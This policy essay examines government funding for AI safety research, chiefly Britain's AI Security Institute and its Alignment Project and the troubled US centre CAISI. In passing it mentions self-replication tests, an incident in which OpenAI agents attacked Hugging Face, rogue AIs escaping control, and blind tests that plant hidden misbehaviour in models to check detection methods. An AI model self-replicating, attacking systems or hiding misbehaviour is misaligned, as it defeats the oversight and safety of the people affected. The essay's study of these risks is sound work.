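AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists the priorities he gave it, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse have nothing to do with extinction, so not all of AISI's budget counts as British spending on existential risk.

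The institute continued its work on loss of control after it was renamed. Five months later it launched a fund for alignment research, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has hired people who could earn much more in industry. It reports in *The Alignment Project* that it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to the best models. The tests described earlier, of whether models could copy themselves across the internet, are an example of what such a team can do. AISI is probably the best evidence that governments can build expertise in this field.

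### The Alignment Project

The fund, called the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science could apply for up to £1 million each. Amazon Web Services contributed up to £5 million in computing credits for experiments that universities can't normally afford. AISI's alignment researchers can help grantees plan and carry out their projects. An advisory board of outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, guides the fund.

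The project also offers venture capital from private investors for alignment work that could become a business. This funding does less to correct underinvestment, since investors who expect a profit have a reason to fund the work without the government's help.

In February 2026 the government announced that the fund had reached £27 million and that AISI had awarded the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million and Microsoft also contributed, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's contribution made up nearly half of the fund's increase from £15 million.

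Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year, as in the earlier example about pay, the £27 million would fund about 90 years of one researcher's work. University researchers usually cost less, so the figure could be two or three times as high. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was more than four times as large as the entire round.

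The round took less than seven months from launch to first awards. That is longer than the six weeks Resolution waited, but AISI had to compare proposals from many countries and disciplines, while Coefficient Giving was considering only one organisation.

It is too early to judge the research, because the first projects have had only nine months and theoretical work can easily take longer than that to produce results. The round is some evidence that the field can use more money, since AISI found about 60 projects it considered worth funding on its first attempt. That supports a programme of tens of millions of pounds a year, but it is little evidence that the field could use billions.

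DSIT announced in February that a second round of the fund would open in the summer, but the project's website now lists applications as closed. The AI Security Institute says, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

A missed funding round matters more in a young field than the loss of the money alone, because it can drive away researchers who were about to join. Suppose a mathematician reads the February announcement, spends the spring working on a proposal and turns down another job to apply, then learns in the summer that there is nothing to apply for. She may well go back to her old subject and, like everyone else, doubt the next announcement. Private donors can disappoint people in the same way, but one of the main arguments for government funding was that it would be steadier.

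Canada's AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research have backed the same fund since its launch, and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined later. A small country can contribute cheaply this way because it can use AISI's staff to choose and supervise projects. The fund is also a modest example of the cooperation that Chevalier thought countries would avoid, though the sums are too small to show much about whether they would share a large cost.

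### Smaller British grants

AISI announced its first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, at an international AI summit in Seoul. The 20 projects it chose are now under way, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. They study what happens when banks, hospitals and power grids come to depend on AI. This research could reduce the damage from an AI catastrophe, but most of its value probably lies in preventing ordinary failures.

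A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits anywhere in the world for research on problems such as cyber-attacks and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The fund can therefore pay for 25 to 100 projects.

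The fund selects them in two stages:

1. Applicants submit a short expression of interest, and AISI replies within two to four weeks.
2. Those it shortlists spend about two weeks writing a full application with help from an AISI researcher, and get a decision within another four weeks.

On this timetable a decision takes eight to ten weeks, which is quick for a government. But AISI pays monthly in arrears, only after grantees report on their progress, and gives advances only in exceptional cases. A university can wait for the money, while a small non-profit may struggle to pay its staff in the meantime.

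Of the British schemes, the Challenge Fund deals most directly with the worry that government will pay for work that would happen anyway. AISI asks for research that would not otherwise occur, and DSIT (2025) promised to give such proposals priority. But every applicant has a reason to claim this, and few reviewers can check it. The fund also excludes companies, which probably does more to avoid the problem because they are the most likely to have done the work themselves.

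Some work on AI security is even further from existential risk. In 2024 the UK government gave £8.22 million to a Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead* presents mainly as a way to protect Britain and its allies against hostile states. AISI is one of the laboratory's partners. A total of public spending on "AI security" could easily include this money, although hardly any of it seems meant for preventing models from escaping human control.

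### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced several hundred million pounds for AI, including £415 million under the heading of security (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

| Item | Public money | Connection with existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million | Direct in part, through research and tests on what advanced models can do |
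| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Indirect, through earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines |
| Other biosecurity | £65 million | Indirect, through disease surveillance and treatments |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million | Slight, through stronger infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Slight, through better cyber defence |

Less than a third of the £415 million goes to AISI, and only AISI would study the models themselves. The other £295 million is for society's defences. This split is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend and to the balance of Shulman and Thornley's package.

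This division of funding is less satisfactory for someone mainly worried about loss of control, because faster vaccines would not help people regain control of an AI system. But the government may have chosen sensibly if alignment research can't yet absorb much more money. Biology and cybersecurity already have many trained people, so a pound spent there is less likely to end up as higher pay for the same few researchers.

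The Treasury has not specified how long the extra £120 million for AISI has to last. If AISI gets it all in one year, its budget of about £60 million would triple for that year. If the money is spread evenly over three years, the budget would rise by two-thirds, to about £100 million a year. The money is for technical standards as well as testing and research, and the Treasury has not promised any of it to the Alignment Project.

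The package also includes £120 million for the government's Sovereign AI programme, according to HM Treasury. Half is for investing in British AI companies and half is for buying new technology from them, some of it for security. Britain is therefore adding about as much money to help its AI industry grow as to help AISI study the dangers, so it may be increasing AI capabilities as well as improving defences. The two amounts are not directly comparable, since the state may earn back an investment in a company but not a grant.

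### Company money in British programmes

Companies fund a good deal of this publicly led work. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million (about $7.5 million), roughly a fifth of the Alignment Project's total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project. OpenAI's contribution is very small for a company of its size, as one would expect if companies underinvest in this research.

Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, explained the contribution by arguing that no organisation working alone would solve the hardest problems, and that independent teams needed to test different assumptions. Her argument supports the case for public funding, because a company that can't easily provide that independence itself can pay a government to do so.

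A weakness of this arrangement is that AISI tests the models of companies that help fund its grants, and those companies could threaten to withdraw their funding. The advisory board also includes a research scientist from Google DeepMind, which stands to gain or lose from some of the findings. Nothing suggests that a company has influenced a grant, and having several governments and donors makes it harder for any one backer to do so. If OpenAI left, the fund would shrink by a fifth but continue.

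The AI Biosecurity Lab depends even more on companies. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million between them. Most of the companies' contribution is credit for using their own models, along with access to some of the most capable ones and technical help (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee.

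The companies that make Claude and ChatGPT supplied two-thirds of the lab's resources. This does little harm to the lab's initial work, because a vaccine works just as well if a company donated the computing power used to design it. But the lab would have a conflict of interest if it were asked to judge whether Claude or ChatGPT had made biological weapons easier to produce.

People also move between the government and the companies. Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's adviser on AI, now leads international affairs at Anthropic and publicly praised the government for opening the lab. AISI has hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and could hardly have found enough people who understand frontier models anywhere else. But some people doubt donors' independence because of much the same ties, so public funding does not automatically make an evaluator independent.

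### American plans for research

American officials have accepted the economic case for funding research that companies neglect, but they have mainly used it to support other kinds of AI research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university science, ran a grant programme specifically for AI safety in 2023, under President Biden. In April 2025, under President Trump, it requested comments on a new national plan for AI research.

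The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give particular attention to areas that "industry is unlikely to address". It argues, much as Nelson and Arrow did, that companies prefer applications that pay off soon, so the government should support important work with distant or uncertain returns. It adds that government-funded research produced neural networks and reinforcement learning long before anyone could sell them.

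The examples, however, include new algorithms, hardware beyond today's designs, AI agents and robots, national security and scientific discovery. They also include research on standards, security and reliability, which could cover some safety work, but they don't mention alignment, interpretability or loss of control. The stated aim is to maintain America's dominance in AI.

Companies may underinvest in basic research on capabilities for the same reason that they underinvest in basic research on safety. A government that funds whatever industry neglects could therefore speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. The argument for public funding also needs the premise that safety research is worth more to the public than capabilities research, which the request for comments doesn't include.

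The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 included a passage on interpretability and robustness, but it set priorities and did not provide money. CAISI's budget for 2026, the first set after the plan, was $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years.

The White House asked Congress to cut the 2026 budget of the NSF, which funds university research, by about 57%, MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reported. Negotiators from both parties settled on a cut of nearly 4%. Although Congress rejected most of the cut this time, the size of the proposal may have made researchers more hesitant to start five-year projects. The negotiators also agreed on $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, including up to $10 million for CAISI.

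### CAISSI's troubles

CAISSI has $10 million to test some of the most complicated products in the world. At $400,000 a person, that would pay for 25 researchers and leave nothing for computers.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director, ABC News reported. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that it was hard to recruit testing experts who could earn far more at companies. Frequent changes of director presumably make recruitment even harder.

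By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. There may be good reasons to withhold some findings, such as those that would help someone build a weapon or break into a network. But publishing nothing removes much of the reason for public funding, because university researchers, smaller developers and other governments learn nothing from results that only officials and the company whose model they tested can use.

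The American car safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. By contrast, CAISSI grew out of an arrangement under which AI companies voluntarily shared information, and it now does not publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests are good.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so their account is less certain than the budget or the departures. Critics fear political staff could change or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money.

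With ten times its budget, CAISI might do much better research and still be unable to publish a result that embarrassed the president or a company he favoured. The problem seems to be that so few people and rules separate its researchers from the White House. Being part of the government doesn't fully explain it, since Britain's institute also belongs to a government department and answers to ministers.

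### Money from Congress

CAISSI has more support in Congress than its budget suggests. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

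An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill. Even if it provided the full $20 million every year, the total after six years would be $120 million, less than Britain's extra £120 million (about $160 million) for AISI.

The committee also voted 29–0 for a bill to make permanent a shared national computing resource for AI researchers and students, which began as a pilot in 2024. Obernolte argued that without it, only large companies might be able to do advanced research. The bill would not reserve any computing power for safety research, but it could help university researchers who lack the equipment to test their ideas.

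A few weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte used the attack to argue for more money, and Kratsios agreed that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The committee's leading Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, had already said she would have supported the $100 million. Four months later, the centre still had $10 million. Leigh's account of politics would predict this delay, although here politicians had a visible accident to respond to.

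In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends $81.06 billion for the departments and agencies the bill covers. The committee supports AI research at NIST and the NSF as one of several fields that make the country more competitive. A $10 million centre would take about one dollar in every 8,100 of that total, and a $100 million centre about one in 810. The United States can clearly afford the larger centre, so the obstacle is the priority Congress gives it.

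The bill is only a proposal. When the committee released its defence bill in mid-November, its chair, Susan Collins, had not said whether or when senators would debate the 2027 bills. The government was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Temporary funding usually keeps agencies at the previous year's level, which makes it hard for a small centre to hire people or buy computing power.

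The Congress elected in November 2026 may be more generous. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants much stricter rules on AI, counts at least 250 Democrats out of 435 members in the new House and 56 out of 100 in the Senate. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin thinks will be very hard to get for any strong AI law at today's level of concern.

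He sees a better chance for CAISSI in the bills that keep the government running, which a president can't veto without risking a shutdown. Money for the centre may not need that protection, because Trump's science adviser has supported more resources for it and, as Fox points out, funding meets less resistance than regulation.

A larger budget would not by itself give CAISI a permanent director or make it publish again. Congress could address this in the same bills, since it already attaches instructions to the money. In the 2026 deal, it told NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, and it could likewise require NIST to publish the results.

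## What a public programme would need

A government that funds research on existential risk should look for projects that are valuable and unlikely to happen without its money. Suppose two projects cost the same. A popular project is worth 100 to society and has a 90% chance of finding another funder, while a neglected project is worth 40 and has a 10% chance. A grant to the popular project adds 10 on average, because the work would probably have gone ahead anyway, compared with 36 for the neglected project.

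### The additionality test

Additionality is the share of funded work that would not have happened without the grant. If V is a project's value and p is the chance that someone else would pay for it, a grant adds

V × (1 − p)

On these numbers, the popular project is the better choice only if its chance of finding another funder is below 64%.

The identity of the other funder also matters, because a donor can spend the money it saves on another project. Suppose the donor's next project is worth 60. Funding the popular project then adds 10 directly and has a 90% chance of freeing the donor's money, which adds an expected 54. The total of 64 is more than the 42 that the neglected project would add, counting freed money in the same way. Officials should therefore try harder to avoid replacing company money than donors' money.

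### What to fund

Product reliability does worst on this test. Companies already have strong reasons to stop chatbots from inventing facts. They can also tell whether their efforts are working because, as Guest and colleagues note, users' reactions and standard tests quickly show whether a model has become more useful.

Alignment theory has far fewer other funders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls public grants essential for exploratory safety research, because most of the cost comes upfront and much of the benefit goes to others. The value of theory is uncertain, however, since most attempts may fail.

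Some experts seem to share that doubt. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate topics in their own fields from a list of 105. The 53 who replied scored each topic from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much progress $10 million would buy in two years. Six of the ten highest-ranked topics concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. The top one was predicting which capabilities will appear as models grow. Practical work generally scored higher than theory.

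This is weak evidence against theory, because two years is a short time for a new theory and only three people rated the importance of the winning topic. The survey also defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses, so a topic could score highly even if it had little to do with extinction.

The ranking also leaves out additionality, which is whether the work would happen only with public funding. Monitoring AI agents scored 19.7 out of a possible 25, but companies have since started doing it every day. If there is an 80% chance that they would do the proposed work themselves, discounting for that chance lowers the score to 3.9. A topic that scored 12 but had a 10% chance of other funding would still score 10.8.

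Companies test their own models, but they cannot evaluate them independently. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may want to understate a model's capabilities to meet regulatory standards. An outside test can therefore be worth paying for even if the company has already run a similar one.

Risk forecasting costs little, and companies have little commercial reason to publish estimates of how likely their products are to kill everyone. Donors already fund some of this forecasting, so public money would add most by keeping the same surveys going for many years. Forecasting what future models can do is more delicate. One expert in the survey worried that such research could also help developers build more capable models.

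The most likely alternative funder of work on society's defences is often another part of the government. A health ministry that relabels its existing disease surveillance as AI safety adds nothing. But O'Brien and colleagues also found eight topics that experts considered very important but out of reach with $10 million over two years. Several were in security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software. Small donors find it hard to support long, expensive projects of this kind, which are fairly normal for governments.

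### The criteria CNAS proposed

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, answered the US government's 2025 request for comments on its AI research plan. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) names four kinds of research that deserve priority.

| CNAS's priority | How it fares on the additionality test |
|---|---|
| Research that informs government policy | Usually well, since companies don't plan research around what officials need to know |
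| Research that helps the government carry out policy | Usually well, for the same reason |
| Research that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or publish | Very well |
| Foundational AI research | Unclear, because companies do some of it and it may advance capabilities |

The test is better because it covers publication as well as the research itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company would do a project worth 100, but only a one-in-three chance that it would then publish the result. The chance of a published result without the grant is 30%, so the grant could add as much as 70, rather than the 10 it would add if only the research counted. In practice it would add somewhat less than 70, because even an unpublished finding can make the company's own models safer.

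CNAS wanted to strengthen American leadership in AI, so its list includes topics that a programme on existential risk should leave to others. For example, it recommends more money for AI in biotechnology, including drug discovery, which already attracts private investors. But its preference for research that assumes AI will keep improving quickly also suits a programme on existential risk. CNAS favours such research because it is worth most if AI turns out to change the world. Similarly, the programme would have little to prevent if AI improved slowly and did no harm.

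### Grants, prizes and other instruments

Governments can pay for research in several ways, and each suits a different reason why the work isn't happening.

| Instrument | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open grants | Many people have promising ideas and the benefits spill over | Committees may prefer safe proposals |
| Government institute | The work needs neutrality and access to secrets | Low pay and political pressure |
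| Programme led by one manager | Several teams have to build parts of one system | Depends heavily on one person's judgment |
| Prize | The goal is clear but nobody knows who can reach it | Entrants have to finance themselves |
| Advance purchase commitment | A useful product has no certain buyer | Officials must be able to specify the product |
| Shared computing power | Researchers have ideas but no equipment | Does little for work that mainly needs people |
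| Tax credit | A company is close to doing the work already | Also rewards work the company had planned |

The American defence research agency DARPA is famous for programmes led by a single manager, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency works in a similar way. The manager picks the teams, moves money between them and ends projects that aren't working. This model could suit secure AI hardware, where chip designers and cryptographers have to meet the same specification. It seems riskier for alignment theory, because experts disagree about the basic approach and a single manager might back only one side. An agency could reduce that risk by hiring two managers who disagree.

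Prizes and purchase commitments need a goal that a judge can check. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* gives the example of equipment that would restrict a data centre to running existing AI models, so that nobody could train new ones there. A government could offer a prize for a working prototype or promise to buy a set number of devices. Delaney doubts that anyone could specify a solution to alignment in the same detail. A government could instead offer a reward of perhaps billions of dollars and have a panel of researchers decide whether someone had solved alignment, but entrants would have to guess what would satisfy the panel.

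A prize also favours people who already have money. A team with a 5% chance of winning $100 million would spend at most $5 million if it cared only about the financial return, and it would have to raise that money first. But a prize can attract more private money than it pays out. Teams invested over $420 million in the Google Lunar XPRIZE, which expired without a winner.

*How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* defines an AMC as a promise to buy or subsidise something if someone can invent and produce it. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to an AMC for pneumococcal vaccines. Regulators know how to test a vaccine, but nobody yet has a comparable test for whether a very capable model is aligned. A looser version is possible in the meantime. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American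 Scientists, recommends that government buyers give priority to AI systems whose workings people can interpret.

Shared computing power helps university researchers who can't afford to run their experiments. It helps less if the main shortage is of people. In Gan's model, extra computing power for safety research adds relatively little when much of the progress needs no dedicated computing power. A programme could offer applicants a choice between money and computing time.

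A modest tax credit only adds research that was already close to profitable. Suppose a company is considering four safety projects that cost $10 million each and are worth $15 million, $9 million, $4 million and $500,000 to it. Without a credit, it does only the first. A 20% credit lowers the cost of each project to $8 million, so the company also does the second. The government pays $4 million in credits and gets one extra $10 million project, which is quite a good deal. But the company still won't do the other two, and a credit would have to exceed 95% to make the $500,000 project profitable. Research on extinction risk is probably more like that project than the $9 million one.

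### Access to frontier models

Researchers who can use only the public version of a chatbot are testing the model and its safeguards together. They need a version without the safeguards to find out what the model itself can do, and access to its internal activity to study why it behaves as it does. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest*, Watney (2023) told Congress that agencies should work out in advance which version of a model companies share, with whom, and who bears the cost.

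Companies currently decide much about government access to their models. AISI has priority access to leading models, but a company could cooperate less after a bad result. CNAS (2025) expects voluntary sharing with the US government to become inadequate as openness becomes a greater disadvantage for companies. A law requiring access would give the strongest guarantee. Until there is one, a government can make access a condition of its contracts with developers. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest tax incentives for companies that submit models to independent evaluation. A tax credit makes more sense for this than for research, because the government is paying for access that only the company can provide.

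### Pay and long-term money

American hiring rules make it hard for the Commerce Department to recruit technical experts quickly and keep them, according to FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. FAS proposes a national AI laboratory as a remedy. A laboratory outside the civil service could set its own salaries, but it would still struggle to match pay at companies that also offer shares. It would have to offer something companies can't, such as the freedom to publish or access to models from several competing developers.

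More flexible contracts would also help. Watney points out that the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology gained the power to make agreements outside the usual contracting rules. He adds that agencies often hesitate to use such powers creatively unless Congress pushes them to.

Annual budgets are a poor fit for long projects. If a five-year project must be renewed every year, with an 80% chance of renewal each time, it has only a 41% chance of reaching its final year. A government could instead commit the full sum upfront and cancel the project only for reasons set out in the agreement, such as a missed milestone. This would give it less freedom to change its plans, but researchers would have a better reason to leave other jobs to join.

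### Selecting and screening projects

Britain's Alignment Project shows how a public programme can select research to fund. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI shortlisted 101, had its staff help those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* assigns the final assessment to a panel independent of those staff. This is a sensible precaution, because people who have helped improve a proposal will naturally want it to be funded.

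The guidance lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team can deliver. None of them covers whether the project would get funding elsewhere. AISI's Challenge Fund does ask applicants this, but they know that answering no will help their application.

A better way to find out is to follow the rejected projects. AISI turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. If 30 of those went ahead anyway, many of the 60 winners probably didn't need the grant either. If only three went ahead, the grants made a large difference. The comparison isn't quite fair, because stronger proposals find other funders more easily. Comparing projects just above and just below the cut-off would be fairer, as would choosing by lottery among proposals that reviewers rate equally.

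Watney wants technical leaders from industry on review panels. They would know which experiments are practical and which ones companies already plan to run. But they might vote against research that could embarrass their employers. A programme could ask them for written advice and let others vote.

In such a small field, a funder's advisers often have ties to applicants, even when no companies are involved. Yoshua Bengio is on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, received one of the 60 grants. Nothing suggests that he influenced the decision. A programme can deal with such cases by publishing who stayed out of which decisions.

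Screening out capability research is harder, because a single project may advance both safety and capabilities. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are using one of the grants to study a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which might help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the models' design speeds up training and improves performance, and a company could adopt that change without using the method to make its models safer.

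That is not enough reason to refuse the grant, since many companies are already trying to speed up training and the grant may add little to their efforts. But reviewers should estimate both effects before approving such a project. They could also ask whether the team can test the safety benefit without developing the speed improvement further.

### Political pressure and publication

A programme that studies powerful companies will sometimes produce results that a company or a minister dislikes. These results are easier to publish if the director has a fixed term and ministers can remove them only for misconduct, or if the law sets the institute's publication rules. The sudden silence of the American testing centre shows why a general promise of openness isn't enough.

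Some results should stay private, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. A workable rule might require publication within 90 days unless a small independent committee finds that the details would help someone build a weapon, attack computer systems or greatly advance dangerous capabilities. The committee could not withhold results because they were embarrassing. When it withheld details, it would still publish the general conclusion, pass the details to people who need them to build safeguards, and review its decision every year.

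Secrecy also makes findings harder to check, so a government could use it to hide poor work. The committee should therefore include scientists who had no part in the research.

The research can also give a government tools it might misuse. Some experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey supported more money for monitoring AI agents but wanted the monitoring to stay outside direct government control, because the same methods can be used for ordinary surveillance. A grant agreement can't prevent that by itself, but it can at least require that the data stay with a non-profit or university rather than the police.

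### Company co-funding

Companies can add money and expertise to a public fund. By the time Watney testified in 2023, OpenAI had started a $1 million grant programme for cyber defence. He considered it far too small to shape research and suggested that the National Science Foundation bring in other funders to expand it.

When OpenAI later contributed to the Alignment Project, it said its money would neither create a new selection process nor influence the existing one, Business Today reported. But the project's published guidance lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. Even if OpenAI has never used that option, a rule barring companies from scoring applications would be more reassuring than OpenAI's promise.

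Companies could also pay into a common pool several years ahead, so that none could punish an unwelcome finding by immediately withdrawing its support. A limit of, say, 10% of the fund per company would reduce the damage if one left. OpenAI provided about 20% of the Alignment Project's funding. Companies should not pay the people who test their models at all, and a levy would be a safer source for that money because the companies couldn't choose to stop paying it.

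### Bengio's laboratories

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly with public money but independent of any single government. This is much more ambitious than a research fund. The laboratories' only mission would be to protect humanity from "rogue" AIs, which pursue harmful goals whether or not a human directs them to.

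He argues that humanity needs a second line of defence because regulation will never be perfect. If an AI more intelligent than people escaped control, defenders would probably need help from AI systems of similar ability. The laboratories would therefore both study how to keep AI under control and build safe defensive AIs.

Bengio rules out companies for this task because safety and profit can require different designs. An AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. He also worries about direct government control, since a government might use the results to gain military power or weaken its opponents at home. The laboratories' rules would forbid military and economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, enforce common safety standards, and perhaps pool computing power and some funding.

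He wants several laboratories so that no single failure is fatal. If one country abandoned democracy, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have comparable AI systems to respond with. The laboratories would share results with each other but keep many of their defensive methods and any advances in capability secret from everyone else.

The main difficulty is that each additional laboratory is another place from which secrets can leak. Suppose each laboratory has a 2% chance of a serious leak per year. The chance of at least one leak in ten years would be 18% for a single laboratory and 64% for a network of five. A leaked defensive AI could be about as dangerous as the AI it was meant to stop.

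The full proposal would also be expensive. Five laboratories that each spent as much on computing as Anthropic did in 2025 would need about $37 billion a year, more than nine times the fund that Fox proposed. And building several more frontier AI systems could speed up the race, even if the builders had better motives than the companies.

A smaller version would avoid much of this. Independent non-profits with public money could study alignment using other developers' models, without competing at the frontier. Bengio's own LawZero partly fits this model. With AISI funding, it is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little drive to act as possible, checks them. Such a laboratory would give up most of Bengio's second line of defence, but a government could fund it now and learn whether independent governance works before trusting it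 with anything more powerful.

### Joint funding between countries

Countries can share the work of choosing projects without pooling all their money. Canada's AI Safety Institute is funding four Canadian researchers' projects as part of the British-led Alignment Project, according to Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute that employs two of them. Each government can then tell voters that it is supporting research at home. But a country with plenty of money and few good applicants may fund weaker projects while better ones elsewhere go unfunded. Each country could instead reserve half its contribution for its own researchers and put the rest into a shared fund.

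Governments could make their contributions conditional so that they don't wait for each other. For example, ten governments might each promise $50 million a year on condition that the total reaches $400 million. A country that hesitates then risks losing the whole programme. This works only if the threshold is high enough. At $400 million, two of the ten could still drop out and benefit from what the other eight paid.

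### Measuring success

Another year without extinction is almost no evidence that a programme works, since the same would very probably have happened without it. A government needs measures that can show a programme is failing before a catastrophe happens.

Blind tests are among the best available ways to measure how well researchers can detect hidden misbehaviour in AI models. One team trains hidden misbehaviour into some models and leaves others alone, and a second team tries to identify the altered ones. Suppose the second team uses a new method to examine 40 models, half of them altered. If it correctly flags 16 of the 20 altered models and wrongly flags two of the 20 others, the method has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Researchers could repeat the test each year to see whether methods improve.

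At the same error rates, if one model in 100 had a real flaw of this kind, only about 7% of the models the method flagged would be flawed. The method could still be useful for deciding which models to investigate, but a regulator shouldn't ban a model on that evidence alone. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

Forecasters can be tested on questions that will be settled soon, such as whether the next generation of models will pass a particular hacking test. If they give a 70% chance to each of 100 events, about 70 should happen. Doing badly on such questions would be a good reason to distrust them, though doing well would not prove that they can predict extinction.

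The programme should also record decisions that its research changed, such as a developer delaying a release after an outside evaluation or a regulator rewriting a safety standard. Evaluators could ask the developer what it plans to do before showing it the results, so that the programme doesn't get credit for decisions the developer would have made anyway. Counting accidents is less reliable, because a rise in reported incidents may only mean that monitoring has improved.

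Theoretical research may produce none of these signs for years. The AI Security Institute requires each Alignment Project grantee to submit a final report on findings and impact, which the Alignment Project team reviews. Both the grantee and that team would like the report to describe a success, so a government should also pay outside reviewers to examine a sample of projects several years later. The reviewers should give full credit to researchers who show convincingly that a promising method fails, because a developer might otherwise have relied on it.
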